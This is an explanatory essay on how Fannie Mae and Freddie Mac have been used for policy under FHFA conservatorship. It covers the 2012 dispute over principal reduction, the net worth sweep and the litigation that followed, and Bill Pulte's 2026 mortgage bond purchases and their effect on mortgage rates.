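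DeMarco saw his refusal as leaving policy to others. In a letter in May, he had written that whether to use public funds from one group of citizens to benefit another "should be determined by Congress" (DeMarco, 2012). But Congress had already given the Treasury the bailout money that would pay the subsidies. FHFA also let the companies take part in small state programs that paid down borrowers' principal with money from the same bailout fund. DeMarco said these programs were different because the states paid the companies in full for the debt forgiven, screened applicants, and had too little money to tempt many people into default.

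### The Treasury's reply

Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner answered DeMarco by letter the same day. "I do not believe it is the best decision for the country", he wrote, as quoted in CNNMoney's *Fannie, Freddie regulator says no to reducing mortgage principal* (2012). He also accused DeMarco of using "selective numbers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulator nixes push to cut mortgage debt of troubled homeowners* (2012). Geithner's figure of up to $1 billion in taxpayer savings came from FHFA's most favorable scenario. DeMarco replied that this scenario unrealistically assumed all 497,000 eligible borrowers would take part.

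Michael Stegman, the Treasury's counselor for housing finance policy, wrote the memo that accompanied Geithner's letter. Swanson's *The Pros and Cons of Principal Reduction* sets out his arguments beside DeMarco's. Stegman wanted servicers to forgive principal only when doing so was worth more than any other modification. He cited an analysis of HAMP loans in which borrowers with principal reductions defaulted less often over the first six months, after allowing for differences between borrowers and loans. He doubted that many people would default on purpose, because they would ruin their credit and risk perjury charges with no guarantee of a modification. The Treasury also offered to pay the administrative costs and to add a test of borrowers' assets.

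Private banks were already forgiving principal, which seemed to support Stegman. Iowa's attorney general, Tom Miller, told reporters that a legal settlement with five large mortgage servicers had produced 82,000 principal reductions without a wave of deliberate defaults, according to American Banker. FHFA answered that a bank can quietly choose whom to help, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have to announce the program nationally and publish rules for more than a thousand servicers. Because of that difference, the banks' experience was weaker evidence than Miller suggested.

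### The campaign to replace DeMarco

Members of Congress had been questioning DeMarco's position since his first refusal. In February two Democratic congressmen, Cummings and Tierney (2012), wrote to him about that refusal and the analyses he claimed to have based it on. After the July decision, Representative Zoe Lofgren accused him of trying to "cook the books" and called on President Obama to replace him. *Are Fannie and Freddie on your side?* (Sterngold, 2012) reported that the economist Paul Krugman also wanted him fired. More than 117,000 people signed a petition whose organizers argued that debt relief would create over a million jobs by increasing homeowners' spending.

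The administration said it had no power to fire DeMarco over a policy disagreement. It had nominated Joseph Smith to run FHFA, but Senate Republicans opposed him. The American Genius quoted a Washington Post report that Geithner had looked for a way to remove DeMarco and gave up after several possible replacements declined the job. According to Orrick's *Debate over FHFA Leadership Resurfaces* (2013), nine state attorneys general asked for a permanent director in March 2013, and their main complaint was about principal forgiveness.

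DeMarco's defenders thought he was doing his job. Mark Calabria, who had helped draft the conservatorship law as a Senate aide and would later run FHFA, wrote for the Cato Institute that the drafters wanted a conservator to restore the companies to health. He saw nothing in its powers about "handing out freebies to underwater borrowers". His account is evidence of what the drafters intended, but Congress had also enacted the separate duty to help homeowners. And if a conservator's job is to restore the companies, a subsidy that made them better off is hard to rule out on that ground alone.

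Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman of the House oversight committee, made a more practical argument. In *Oversight Chairman Issa Statement on FHFA Decision* (2012), he claimed that lowering payments had proved cheaper and more effective than cutting principal, a claim that later research could test.

### Mel Watt and the program of April 2016

In May 2013 Obama nominated Mel Watt, a Democratic congressman from North Carolina, as permanent director. The Senate confirmed him that December, after Democrats changed its rules so that a simple majority could end debate on most nominations. He took office on 6 January 2014.

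Watt kept the ban on principal reduction, though supporters of reduction had expected a quick change. Massachusetts Attorney General Martha Coakley was still pressing FHFA to lift the ban during Watt's first year, according to the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau's *AG Coakley Urges FHFA to Use Buyback Programs and Principal Reductions*.

Watt finally announced a program on 14 April 2016, after what FHFA's *Principal Reduction Modification* page describes as an extensive evaluation. It was a one-time offer to owner-occupants who owed no more than $250,000, owed more than 115 percent of the home's value, and were at least 90 days behind on their payments on 1 March 2016. FHFA estimated that about 33,000 borrowers would qualify, compared with 497,000 in its 2012 analysis.

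The cutoff date addressed DeMarco's worry about deliberate defaults. It fell six weeks before the announcement, so nobody could qualify by stopping payments after hearing about the program. FHFA could have set a similar cutoff in 2012, although it would have excluded people who later fell behind for honest reasons. Stegman's offer of an asset test shows that the Treasury was open to tighter rules, so a narrower agreement may have been possible then.

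### Who was right about default?

Research before the dispute tended to support the Treasury. Haughwout, Okah and Tracy (2009), in *Second Chances*, studied modified subprime loans and found that borrowers were less likely to default again when lenders lowered their payments by forgiving principal rather than by cutting the interest rate. But lenders had chosen which borrowers got each kind of help, and they may have forgiven principal for those most likely to recover.

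FHFA's own records supported the opposite conclusion. Among Fannie Mae's HAMP loans, 76 percent of borrowers who owed no more than 80 percent of their house's value were up to date a year after modification, compared with 72 percent of those who owed more than 190 percent. That is a small difference for such a large gap in debt. The size of the payment cut mattered more. Among borrowers whose payments fell by over 30 percent, 79 percent were up to date, compared with 59 percent of those whose payments did not fall. FHFA acknowledged that the analysis was not definitive.

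Ganong and Noel (2020) provided a much better test in *Liquidity versus Wealth in Household Debt Obligations*. Under HAMP, servicers calculated what each loan would be worth with and without forgiveness, and were more likely to forgive debt when forgiveness made the loan worth more. Ganong and Noel compared borrowers just on either side of the point where the two values were equal. The two groups were otherwise similar and got similar cuts in their monthly payments, but borrowers who received forgiveness had about $70,000 more of their debt canceled. The extra forgiveness had no significant effect on their defaults or spending.

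Ganong and Noel also found that modifications did reduce default when they lowered payments by lengthening the loan, with little change in the overall value of the debt. In a related report for the JPMorgan Chase Institute, *Mortgage Modifications after the Great Recession*, Farrell, Bhagat and colleagues (2017) estimated that a 10 percent cut in payments lowered the default rate by 22 percent.

*The Effect of Negative Equity on Mortgage Default* (Scharlemann and Shore, 2016) found results somewhat more favorable to principal reduction, using a different feature of HAMP's rules. The amount forgiven rose with how far underwater the borrower was, but stopped rising once the payment had fallen to 31 percent of income. If forgiveness prevents defaults, the slope of the default rate should change at the same point. The paper estimated that forgiving an average of 28 percent of the balance lowered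 the share of loans becoming seriously delinquent each quarter from 3.8 to 3.1 percent.

That is a reduction of almost a fifth, but on a hundred loans of $200,000 each, it would mean forgiving up to $5.6 million to prevent about four serious delinquencies over two years. So whichever of the two studies is closer to the truth, Issa was right that payment cuts were better value. The Treasury's model had assumed that smaller debts would prevent many more defaults than they did, so even FHFA's estimates of the benefit were probably too high. However, HAMP typically left these borrowers owing more than their houses were worth. Forgiving enough to give them equity again might have worked better, but it would have cost much more.

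The evidence on deliberate default is more mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found little sign of it under HAMP as a whole. But *Mortgage Modification and Strategic Behavior* (Mayer, Morrison and colleagues, 2014) examined a 2008 legal settlement in which the lender Countrywide agreed to modify the loans of seriously delinquent borrowers. Countrywide's monthly delinquency rate rose by about 10 percent relative to similar loans from other lenders as soon as the settlement was announced. The rise was largest among borrowers who had seemed least likely to default.

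FHFA had found that about 5 percent of borrowers who were up to date fell seriously behind within six months. Raising that rate by a tenth, from 5 to 5.5 percent, among the 1.4 million possible candidates would add roughly 1,200 defaults a month. The added defaults would exceed the low end of FHFA's break-even range within three months, but would take more than a year to exceed the high end. This is only a rough guide because Countrywide's borrowers were riskier than most of Fannie Mae's, but DeMarco's concern was reasonable.

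### What protected the refusal?

The law helped DeMarco refuse by giving him duties to cite and limiting the president's power to remove him, but it didn't require him to. Watt approved principal reduction under the same law, and DeMarco could probably have done the same if he had given more weight to helping homeowners or had left the Treasury's subsidy out of his calculations.

It also mattered that the administration could not easily replace DeMarco, a career civil servant. He was not entirely independent of the president, since Obama had made him acting director in August 2009, as FHFA's *Federal Housing Finance Agency Announces Departure of Edward J. DeMarco* records. The job was meant to be temporary, but he kept it for more than four years, largely because the Senate would not confirm a successor. New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, argued in 2013 that Obama could immediately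 replace him with one of FHFA's deputy directors, according to Legal Newsline. If Schneiderman was right, DeMarco kept the job partly because the administration was reluctant to try this and doubted it could find a deputy who would decide differently.

Publishing the calculation gave DeMarco's opponents their best number, the $1 billion, and they used it against him within hours. But it also made his refusal harder to portray as plainly irrational, because they were arguing for a modest saving under favorable assumptions.

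Watt, the new director, did change the policy, though it is hard to say how much of the change was due to him. House prices had been recovering since 2012, so fewer borrowers owed far more than their homes were worth, and a program was cheaper to offer. Watt also took more than two years to act and kept the program small, so he may have shared some of DeMarco's doubts. The change came too late for most of the borrowers in the original dispute, because by 2016 they had caught up on their payments, had their loans modified in other ways, or lost their homes.

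## Who may direct the conservator, and who gets the firms' earnings?

On 17 August 2012, less than three weeks after he refused to let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac forgive principal, DeMarco agreed to give the Treasury nearly all of their future profits. The shareholders still owned the companies on paper but could expect nothing from them. They sued, and the courts had to decide whom a conservator may favor and who may direct it. Congress had already found a way to raise a smaller sum from the two companies eight months before the agreement.

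### A mortgage fee that paid for a tax cut

In December 2011 Congress extended a payroll tax cut for two more months. To cover the cost, section 401 of the Temporary Payroll Tax Cut Continuation Act required FHFA to have both companies raise the fee they charge for guaranteeing loans. The increase had to average at least 0.1 percent of the loan balance a year, and the companies had to send it to the Treasury.

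Lenders generally pass the fee on through the interest rate, so a borrower with a new $200,000 mortgage pays about $200 a year. The tax cut was worth 2 percent of wages, or about $167 over the two months to someone earning $50,000. A worker with that salary and mortgage would pay more in fees within the first year than the tax cut saved.

The increase was due to end in October 2021. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, passed that November, extended it to 1 October 2032, so a fee that Congress introduced to fund two months of tax relief will have lasted more than twenty years.

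This is policy use, because a manager acting for the companies might well have raised the fee but would have kept the money to rebuild capital. But Congress, not FHFA, voted for the increase, set a minimum and gave it an end date. The August 2012 change was an agreement between two government agencies, with no vote and no upper limit on what the Treasury could receive.

### Borrowing from the Treasury to pay the Treasury

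Under the rescue agreement of September 2008, a company could draw money from the Treasury after any quarter in which it owed more than it owned. Each dollar drawn added a dollar to the Treasury's "liquidation preference", the amount it would collect ahead of all other shareholders if the company closed. The company also owed the Treasury a cash dividend of 10 percent a year on that amount. In December 2009 the Treasury promised unlimited support through 2012, after which a cap would return.

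A 10 percent dividend is a heavy burden for a recovering company. Suppose a company has a liquidation preference of $100 billion, has no spare capital, and earns $6 billion a year. It owes $10 billion in dividends, so it draws $4 billion from the Treasury and pays it straight back. The draw raises the liquidation preference to $104 billion, so the next dividend is $10.4 billion and the company has to draw $4.4 billion. After ten years it will have drawn about $64 billion, despite making a profit every year.

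According to the Supreme Court, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had drawn over $187 billion from the Treasury by the middle of 2012 and had used $26 billion of it to pay dividends back to the Treasury. The dividend records in the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae’s and Freddie Mac’s Financial Status* show total payments of about $46 billion by then, so the companies had borrowed more than half of what they paid.

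The Treasury lost no cash through this, because the money came straight back. But once the cap returned, each draw would use up part of the Treasury's commitment and leave less to cover real losses. FHFA and the Treasury gave this as their reason for changing the dividend, and the companies' record from 2009 to 2011 supported it.

### What the amendment took

The amendment replaced the 10 percent dividend with a formula. If a company's net worth at the end of a quarter was above a small reserve, initially $3 billion, the company paid the whole excess to the Treasury. Otherwise it paid nothing. The shareholders called this the "net worth sweep".

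The Treasury held about $117.1 billion of senior preferred stock in Fannie Mae, so the old dividend would have been about $11.7 billion a year, or $2.9 billion a quarter. The Congressional Research Service's figures for the first three quarters of 2013 allow a comparison:

| Quarter of 2013 | 10 percent dividend | Dividend after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2.9 billion | $4.2 billion |
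| Second | $2.9 billion | $59.4 billion |
| Third | $2.9 billion | $10.2 billion |
| Total | $8.8 billion | $73.8 billion |

The difference is about $65 billion over nine months. Even if Fannie Mae had paid nothing in the last quarter, it would have paid $62 billion more that year than the old terms required. The second payment was very large mainly because Fannie Mae now expected to earn enough to use its past losses against future taxes. This allowed it to count the tax savings as an asset, and the formula transferred their value to the Treasury.

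According to *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. Federal Housing Finance Agency*, a July 2026 appeals court ruling published on FindLaw, the two companies together paid $130 billion in 2013, when the old dividend would have cost them $19 billion. By the end of 2022, the extra payments totaled $151.2 billion.

By the end of 2016 the Treasury had received roughly $255 billion in dividends on the $187 billion it had put in. None of the dividends counted as repayment, so its claim was as large as ever.

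FHFA and the Treasury later changed the terms again, and since January 2021 the companies have kept their earnings until they reach certain capital levels. Fannie Mae's *2Q 2026 Multifamily Earnings Highlights* (2026) reports that its net worth was $116.5 billion at the end of June. But the Treasury's liquidation preference grows by the same amount as the companies' net worth, so the Treasury still gains a claim on the earnings they keep. Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review* puts the preference at roughly $388 billion for the two companies, about twice what it was in 2013.

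### Was the circular borrowing a good enough reason?

The shareholders replied that the problem was already ending when FHFA acted. In the first half of 2012, Fannie Mae earned $7.8 billion and owed $5.8 billion in dividends, while Freddie Mac earned about as much as it owed. Two weeks before the announcement, FHFA and the Treasury received a report showing that the companies' latest quarterly profits exceeded the dividend. They responded with a "renewed push" for the amendment, according to the ruling on FindLaw.

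The shareholders also argued that the companies could have paid in stock instead of cash, by letting the liquidation preference grow. The Supreme Court thought this misread the agreement. An unpaid cash dividend remained due, and the dividend rate rose from 10 to 12 percent until the company paid it, so the companies would have owed more later.

In hindsight the shareholders were right about the profits. The old dividend would have cost about $19 billion a year. In 2015 and 2016 the companies paid less than that under the new formula, and they would have fallen about $7 billion short of the old dividend over the two years. But the profits they would have kept from 2013 and 2014 would have covered that gap many times over.

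Few people expected this in 2012, though. The Congressional Research Service's 2013 report cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that dividends would total $30 billion over the five years to 2017, but Fannie Mae paid almost twice that in one quarter.

Whatever the forecasts showed, the official reason, stopping the companies from borrowing to pay dividends, explains why they should never pay more than their profits but not why they had to hand over all of them. To stop the borrowing, FHFA and the Treasury only had to limit the fixed dividend to what the companies earned. They later agreed to such a term. Under the 2021 amendment, once the companies have enough capital, the dividend will be 10 percent of the liquidation preference or the quarter's increase in net worth, whichever is lower. The Treasury would naturally have wanted something in return for giving up a fixed dividend, but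 a manager working only for Fannie Mae would surely have asked for a limit.

### Orders from other agencies

FHFA negotiated the amendment on the companies' behalf, and the law was supposed to let it do so without taking orders. Section 4617 protects FHFA from "direction or supervision" by other agencies, including the Treasury and state regulators, whether it acts as conservator or receiver.

But the clause covers only orders, so another agency can still gain control by contract. Through the rescue agreement, FHFA gave the Treasury a veto over the companies' dividends to other shareholders, which the Treasury could not have obtained by order. The clause also does not restrict Congress, as the guarantee fee showed, because Congress is not an agency.

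The president is probably not an "agency" under section 4617 either. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not one under the main federal law on administrative procedure, and nothing in section 4617 suggests a wider meaning. In 2008 this mattered less, because the president could dismiss FHFA's director only "for cause" during a five-year term. The Supreme Court considered both that protection and the 2012 amendment in *Collins v. Yellen*.

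### Why the conservator may put the public first

The shareholders argued that FHFA had exceeded its powers as conservator. Section 4617(f) forbids courts to "restrain or affect" what FHFA does as conservator, but all nine justices agreed that this bar applies only while FHFA stays within its powers. The Court therefore had to decide whether those powers covered the amendment.

Justice Samuel Alito's opinion began by noting that FHFA, like other conservators, has a mission of rehabilitation. He treated the repair work listed in section 4617 as mandatory, a stricter reading than the statute's "may" suggests.

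Alito reasoned that because the best-interests clause ends with the words "or the Agency", FHFA may rehabilitate a company in a way that is not best for the company but benefits the agency "and, by extension, the public it serves".

FHFA could reasonably have thought that the amendment helped people who depend on a stable mortgage market, because it kept the Treasury's whole commitment available for bad quarters. Whether the companies or their shareholders were worse off made no difference. The Court expressly declined to decide whether the amendment was a good business decision.

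The shareholders also argued that a company unable to build capital is on its way to liquidation, and that only a receiver may liquidate. Alito answered that the companies were plainly still in business, having bought at least 11 million mortgages between 2012 and 2016.

### Why the president may dismiss the director

The shareholders won their second claim in principle but gained little else from it. They argued that the limit on dismissing FHFA's director was unconstitutional. The government agreed, so the Court appointed an outside lawyer, Aaron Nielson, to defend the limit.

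A year earlier, in *Seila Law*, the Court had struck down a similar limit on removing the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It reasoned that the president is elected to run the executive branch and answers to voters for it, and that an agency with a single head whom the president can't remove exercises government power that no elected person controls.

Nielson argued that FHFA was different because it regulates only a few companies, those companies are partly public, and "for cause" is a mild restriction that would allow dismissal for disobeying a lawful order. The Court replied that FHFA's decisions affect millions of home buyers, and that even a modest restriction is too much when one person runs an agency. It said the president must be free to dismiss a director over a policy disagreement or a loss of confidence. Six justices joined this part of the opinion, and Elena Kagan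 agreed with the result.

Nielson also argued that a conservator stands in the company's place, so it acts as a private party and doesn't use executive power. Alito rejected this partly because the Court had just decided that FHFA, unlike an ordinary conservator, can put its own interests and the public's above the company's. FHFA was therefore carrying out a law made by Congress, which is executive work.

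However, the Court refused to undo the amendment, because the officials who adopted it and carried it out had been validly in office. It also held that the limit on dismissal had never covered acting directors such as DeMarco. On that reading, Obama could have dismissed him at any time for refusing principal reduction. The administration had said that it could not, so a shared misunderstanding of the law seems to have partly protected DeMarco's refusal.

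### The effect of the two holdings together

The first holding lets the conservator sacrifice the company's interests to the public's. The second lets the president fire the person who decides what the public's interests are because the two disagree.

President Biden dismissed Mark Calabria, the director whom Trump had appointed, on the day of the decision. The protection against orders from other agencies is still in force, but it now matters much less, because a Treasury secretary who cannot instruct FHFA's director can ask the president to do so, and the president can dismiss either of them. The officials on both sides of the rescue agreement therefore answer to the president. President Trump publicly gave instructions for the companies in 2026.

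A respectable argument for this arrangement is that someone has to decide what the public interest requires, and voters can remove a president but not a regulator. The drawback is that the interests of the public and the current government can differ, yet become very hard to separate in practice. A director who thinks an order is good for the president and bad for the public can refuse it, but the president can then remove the director.

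### The jury's award

Some shareholders had also sued for breach of contract. Under state law, every contract carries an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which bars each side from using its discretion arbitrarily or unreasonably to deprive the other of what it reasonably expected. The shareholders claimed that the amendment breached this covenant by ending any chance of a dividend.

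A first jury failed to agree in 2022. A second found for the shareholders in 2023 and awarded them $612.4 million, after deliberating for ten hours according to Kessler Topaz's *Fannie Mae/Freddie Mac*, a page by one of the shareholders' law firms. The award was a little under 40 percent of the loss the shareholders claimed, which was the $1.6 billion that the shares lost on the day of the announcement. Interest brought the judgment to $812 million. FHFA's own acting director testified that the companies would have been better off keeping some of their earnings.

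FHFA appealed, mainly on the ground that *Collins* had settled the matter. The appeals court in Washington ruled against it on 24 July 2026, and Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026) lists five FHFA arguments that the court rejected. On the main one, the judges reasoned that *Collins* concerned whether FHFA could reasonably think the amendment served the public, while the jury had to decide whether it fitted what shareholders could reasonably expect, so the two conclusions are compatible. FHFA's wide discretion did not help it either, because the implied covenant matters most when one side has such discretion.

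In early October 2026, the full appeals court declined to rehear the case, according to Asianet Newsable. FHFA can still ask the Supreme Court to take it.

The award did not return the money. Some plaintiffs also wanted about $48 billion, roughly what investors had originally paid for their shares, but the judges held that awarding it would unwind the shareholders' contracts and so interfere with the conservator. Other shareholders argued that the government had taken their property without paying for it, which the Constitution forbids. Orrick (2025) reports that those claims failed too, under an earlier ruling that Congress had let FHFA put the public's interests above the shareholders'.

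### Does a conservator for the public have any limits?

Nielson's *Three Views of the Administrative State* quotes a suggestion from the oral argument in *Collins* that giving the companies' net worth to the Treasury amounts to "nationalizing the company". If a conservator may do that in the public interest, a critic can fairly ask what it may not do, since almost any use of two companies that support about half of the country's mortgages will help somebody. The appeals court accepted that the statute has no standard for how FHFA is to judge its own best interests. FHFA also doesn't need Congress for its budget, since it charges its costs to the companies and banks it regulates.

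The Court also moved quickly from "the Agency" to "the public." A similar clause in the law on failed banks lets the FDIC act in its own best interests, but the FDIC has an insurance fund to protect. One could read FHFA's clause just as narrowly, as covering the agency's own costs and legal risks. The Court's reading fits FHFA's duty to the mortgage market better, but it gives the conservator far more freedom.

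A conservator's power still has some limits. Suppose FHFA ordered Fannie Mae to put $10 billion into a naval shipyard. The public might benefit, but building ships is not Fannie Mae's business and would not make it financially sound. A court could stop the investment, because section 4617(f) shields a conservator's actions from courts only when they are within its powers. FHFA also couldn't sell all of Fannie Mae's assets and close it without first becoming its receiver.

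If FHFA ordered Fannie Mae to guarantee loans without charging fees during a two-year recession, a court would very probably not block the order. The policy would cost billions of dollars, but guaranteeing loans is mortgage business, and FHFA could argue that a stronger housing market protects the guarantees already on Fannie Mae's books.

The duty to rehabilitate should be the main limit in cases like that, but the 2012 amendment shows how little it requires. The Court accepted that the amendment "made certain" the companies could never build up capital, repay the Treasury or leave conservatorship, yet still counted it as a path of rehabilitation. By that standard, most measures that keep a company open would qualify.

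In the Court's defense, the case was unusual. The companies had depended on public money for years, and the benefit the Court relied on was a stable mortgage market, which the companies exist to support. The Court did not hold that FHFA may use them simply to raise revenue, but it asked only whether FHFA could reasonably have reached its conclusion. A director who wanted revenue would need a plausible argument about market stability, which isn't hard to find.

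The jury's award attaches a small financial cost to the sweep. The full $812 million is about half of one percent of the extra money the Treasury had received by the end of 2022, and the Treasury was not a defendant at the trial. The appeals court also pointed out that anyone who bought newly issued shares from now on could hardly call another sweep unexpected. The contract claim therefore protects investors mainly against a first, unexpected sweep.

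So the critic is largely right about what courts will stop, at least while the conservator keeps the companies open and in the mortgage business. Congress could set firmer limits, and it gave FHFA exact instructions on the guarantee fee. But the best-interests clause still had its 2008 wording when the appeals court quoted it in July 2026.

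## How are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used for policy today, and why are they still in custody?

Presidents of both parties kept using Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for policy after the mortgage crisis had passed. In March 2020 the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law, let people with federally backed mortgages put off their payments for up to a year just by stating that the pandemic had hurt their finances. FHFA also had the two companies suspend foreclosures. Its director, Mark Calabria, who had once objected to "freebies" for underwater borrowers, tried to recover the cost. From December 2020 the companies charged an extra 0.5 percent on most refinanced loans, or $1,500 on a $300,000 loan. His successor, Sandra Thompson, ended the fee the following summer.

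Under President Biden, Thompson had both companies write "equitable housing finance plans" to narrow racial gaps in home ownership. The plans included help with down payments and ways for renters to build credit through their rent payments. FHFA dropped the plans after President Trump returned to office in 2025.

Congress had ordered the payment pauses, and FHFA's director had ordered the equitable plans. In January 2026 the president himself gave the companies an order in a social media post.

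### One man in charge of the regulator and both companies

Bill Pulte became director of FHFA in March 2025. He soon fired 14 of the 25 board members at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and made himself chairman of both. A presenter on WBUR (2025) said this made "the regulator and the regulated basically the same".

Critics dispute that Pulte, as FHFA's director, can lawfully chair the companies' boards. The 2008 law that created FHFA bars its director from holding any office or position in a company the agency regulates, which on a plain reading includes chairman of the board. The best defense is probably that a conservator already has all the powers of the companies' directors, so Pulte gained no new authority.

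That is roughly true of his formal powers. But a separate board, even one that owes its duties only to the conservator, contains people who know the business and can object or resign. Pulte also weakened other checks. The companies fired executives during his tenure, and Fannie Mae fired ethics officials who were investigating him and his allies, according to the Associated Press report *From $40 billion to $225 billion* (Slodysko, 2026). In October 2026 Pulte announced deep cuts to the office of FHFA's inspector general, which was reportedly investigating him too. The office's acting head told Congress he would have to lay off about 40 investigators. Pulte justified the cuts by saying the office cost more, relative to its agency's spending, than comparable offices elsewhere, according to Mother Jones' *Bill Pulte said he was cracking down on fraud* (2026).

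A 2025 episode shows why it matters who can object. Fannie Mae's head of marketing, acting on Pulte's behalf, gave the company's confidential mortgage pricing data to Freddie Mac. The two are supposed to compete, and senior Fannie Mae staff warned that the disclosure could expose Fannie Mae to claims of fixing mortgage rates, according to emails described by Fortune (2025).

Pulte has also used the companies' market position to pressure other businesses. In August 2026 he threatened build-to-order home builders with a price curb through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac because he was unhappy with a report that they had retreated from serving first-time buyers (Sinnock, 2026, *Pulte threatens build-to-order companies with GSE price curb*). In September he changed how the companies use credit scores. When setting fees, they had treated a score from VantageScore, a newer rival to the dominant firm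 FICO, as if it were 20 points lower. Pulte put both scores on the same scale, and FICO lost more than $4 billion in market value by the next morning, according to Protos' *Bill Pulte’s tweet cost FICO shareholders $4 billion*.

More competition among credit scores could well help borrowers. But if the 20 points reflected a real difference in risk, the companies are now undercharging for some loans. A manager acting only in the companies' interest would have wanted evidence before making the change.

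Pulte's use of mortgage records is harder to describe as policy. He urged the Justice Department to prosecute several officials over alleged inaccuracies in their mortgage applications, and presented this as a crackdown on fraud. Almost all of the officials were Democrats or Democratic appointees who had clashed with Trump. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, is looking into whether he misused his position to get the information.

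### How buying bonds lowers mortgage rates

On 8 January 2026 Trump announced $200 billion of mortgage bond purchases, which he said would "drive Mortgage Rates DOWN", according to Axios' *Trump wants to buy $200B in mortgage bonds to lower housing costs* (2026). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were to buy the bonds. The Federal Reserve normally decides on such purchases, and Bloomberg's *Trump’s $200 Billion MBS Order Asserts New Power Over Markets* (2026) described the order as a broader claim of presidential power.

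A mortgage-backed security pays its owner a fixed stream of interest, so its yield falls when its price rises. For example, a bond that pays $5 a year yields 5 percent at a price of $100, but only about 4.9 percent if a large new buyer pushes the price up to $102. Lenders then get a better price for new mortgages that are packaged into these securities, and competition pushes them to pass some of the gain on to borrowers as a lower interest rate.

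Analysts measure the effect of a purchase program by the spread, the gap between yields on mortgage bonds (or mortgage rates themselves) and yields on US Treasury bonds. The two usually move together because the same news about inflation and growth affects both. If the program works, mortgage yields should fall relative to Treasury yields.

About $9 trillion of these bonds are outstanding, so $200 billion is just over 2 percent of the market. *Trump's plan to make housing affordable is faltering* (O'Donnell, 2026) reported that analysts thought the full program could cut mortgage rates by up to 0.25 percentage points. That would save a borrower with a new $300,000 mortgage just under $50 a month. Edward DeMarco, who had refused principal reduction in 2012 and now runs a housing finance trade group, called a cut of that size "not a needle-mover".

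The two percent figure understates the program's size. Most owners of mortgage bonds are not trying to sell them, so the price depends heavily on how many new bonds investors have to absorb. Loomis Sayles' *Three Questions on GSEs’ $200 Billion Agency MBS Purchase Program* put the net new supply for 2026 at around $400 billion, counting the bonds that the Federal Reserve was letting run off its books. The companies would be buying about half of that. Wells Fargo analysts estimated that even $100 billion of purchases could narrow the spread by 0.2 points, according to HousingWire.

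Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more modest aim, which was for the companies' purchases to roughly match the pace at which the Federal Reserve is shrinking its own holdings of mortgage bonds, as reported by Derby in *Trump's mortgage-backed bond purchases not moving needle on housing costs*. The Fed bought these bonds on a huge scale during the pandemic and has since let about $15 billion a month mature without replacing them. At that pace, $200 billion would last about 13 months. But most analysts think the Fed's slow withdrawal has had no measurable effect on mortgage rates, and if they are right, offsetting it would not have much effect either.

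### The new holding limits

On 12 January FHFA emailed both companies to raise each one's limit on mortgage bond holdings from $40 billion to $225 billion, effective immediately. The agency told them to "exert meaningful downward pressure" on rates. They had to submit purchasing plans but could start buying before FHFA approved the plans.

The old limits were meant to reduce the interest-rate risk that Fannie Mae takes on when it owns a bond as well as guaranteeing it. If it borrows $200 billion at 4 percent to buy bonds that yield 5.5 percent, it earns $3 billion a year. If its borrowing costs then rise to 6 percent and it has not hedged, it loses $1 billion a year instead. After the 2008 bailout, officials of both parties agreed that the companies should hold far fewer bonds, and the Treasury and FHFA reduced the limits over many years.

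Slodysko calculated that the new limits would allow the companies to buy about $170 billion more than Trump had ordered. Pulte called the story "fake news" and insisted that the purchases would not exceed $200 billion. He said he had only given the companies legal flexibility.

The companies probably had less room to buy mortgages than the dispute suggested. Under its rescue agreement with the Treasury, each can hold no more than $225 billion of mortgages, including both loans and bonds. Their combined portfolios had reached $272 billion in December, according to the Risk.net article *Fannie, Freddie mortgage buying unlikely to drive rates*. That left $178 billion under the combined cap of $450 billion, less than Trump's order alone called for. However, the cap is part of a contract between FHFA and the Treasury, so the two agencies could raise it without asking Congress.

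Money also limited how many bonds Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy. The Fed can create the money it spends on bonds, but the two companies have to use their own cash or borrow. Analysts told Slodysko that neither company seemed to have enough cash or liquid assets for a $225 billion purchase.

### What happened to mortgage rates

The announcement had an immediate effect. The gap between mortgage rates and the 10-year Treasury yield shrank from 2.09 to 2.01 percentage points in the week of the order, according to the *Chart of the Week* in the Mortgage Bankers Association's MBA NewsLink. At its January meeting, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee heard that mortgage bond yields had shown a "notable decline" relative to Treasuries. But the *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) add that little extra refinancing was likely, because most homeowners already had much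 lower rates than those on offer.

The average 30-year rate later fell below 6 percent for the first time since 2022, but most of the decline had causes other than the program. Eric Hagen, an analyst at the brokerage BTIG, looked at a fall from 6.20 to 5.95 percent and attributed about 0.15 points of it to lower Treasury yields and only 0.05 to 0.1 points to narrower spreads on mortgage bonds, according to Briefly's *Fannie and Freddie add $12.5B MBS in January, help to ease rates*. On a $300,000 mortgage, a cut of 0.05 to 0.1 points saves about $10 to $19 a month.

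The companies then made large purchases in March, when the bond market was falling. Bloomberg's *Fannie, Freddie Place Large Bids for Mortgage-Backed Securities* (2026) cited a person with direct knowledge who said they were taking advantage of the selloff. After that, they stopped adding to their holdings. The following figures combine the companies' monthly reports, as given by Baynes (2026) in *Pulte says Fannie and Freddie will begin ramping up MBS purchases*, with the housing economist Tom Lawler's calculations of the change since December, published by McBride (2026) in *Lawler*. The December, August and October totals are derived from these two sources.

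| End of month | Mortgage bonds held by both companies | Change since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About $117 billion | None |
| April 2026 | $168 billion | +$51 billion |
| July 2026 | $155 billion | +$38 billion |
| August 2026 | About $156 billion | +$39 billion |
| October 2026 | About $175 billion | +$58 billion |

The companies bought more than these changes suggest, because homeowners were paying off some of the loans behind the bonds the companies already held. Even so, after almost ten months their holdings had grown by less than a third of the $200 billion.

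By September mortgage rates were near 7 percent, partly because the Iran war had disrupted oil supplies. Spreads had also widened, so the war wasn't the only cause. Lawler found that spreads were well above their level before Trump's post. McBride's later *Lawler* update (2026) reports that by the end of November they were the widest since the summer of 2025.

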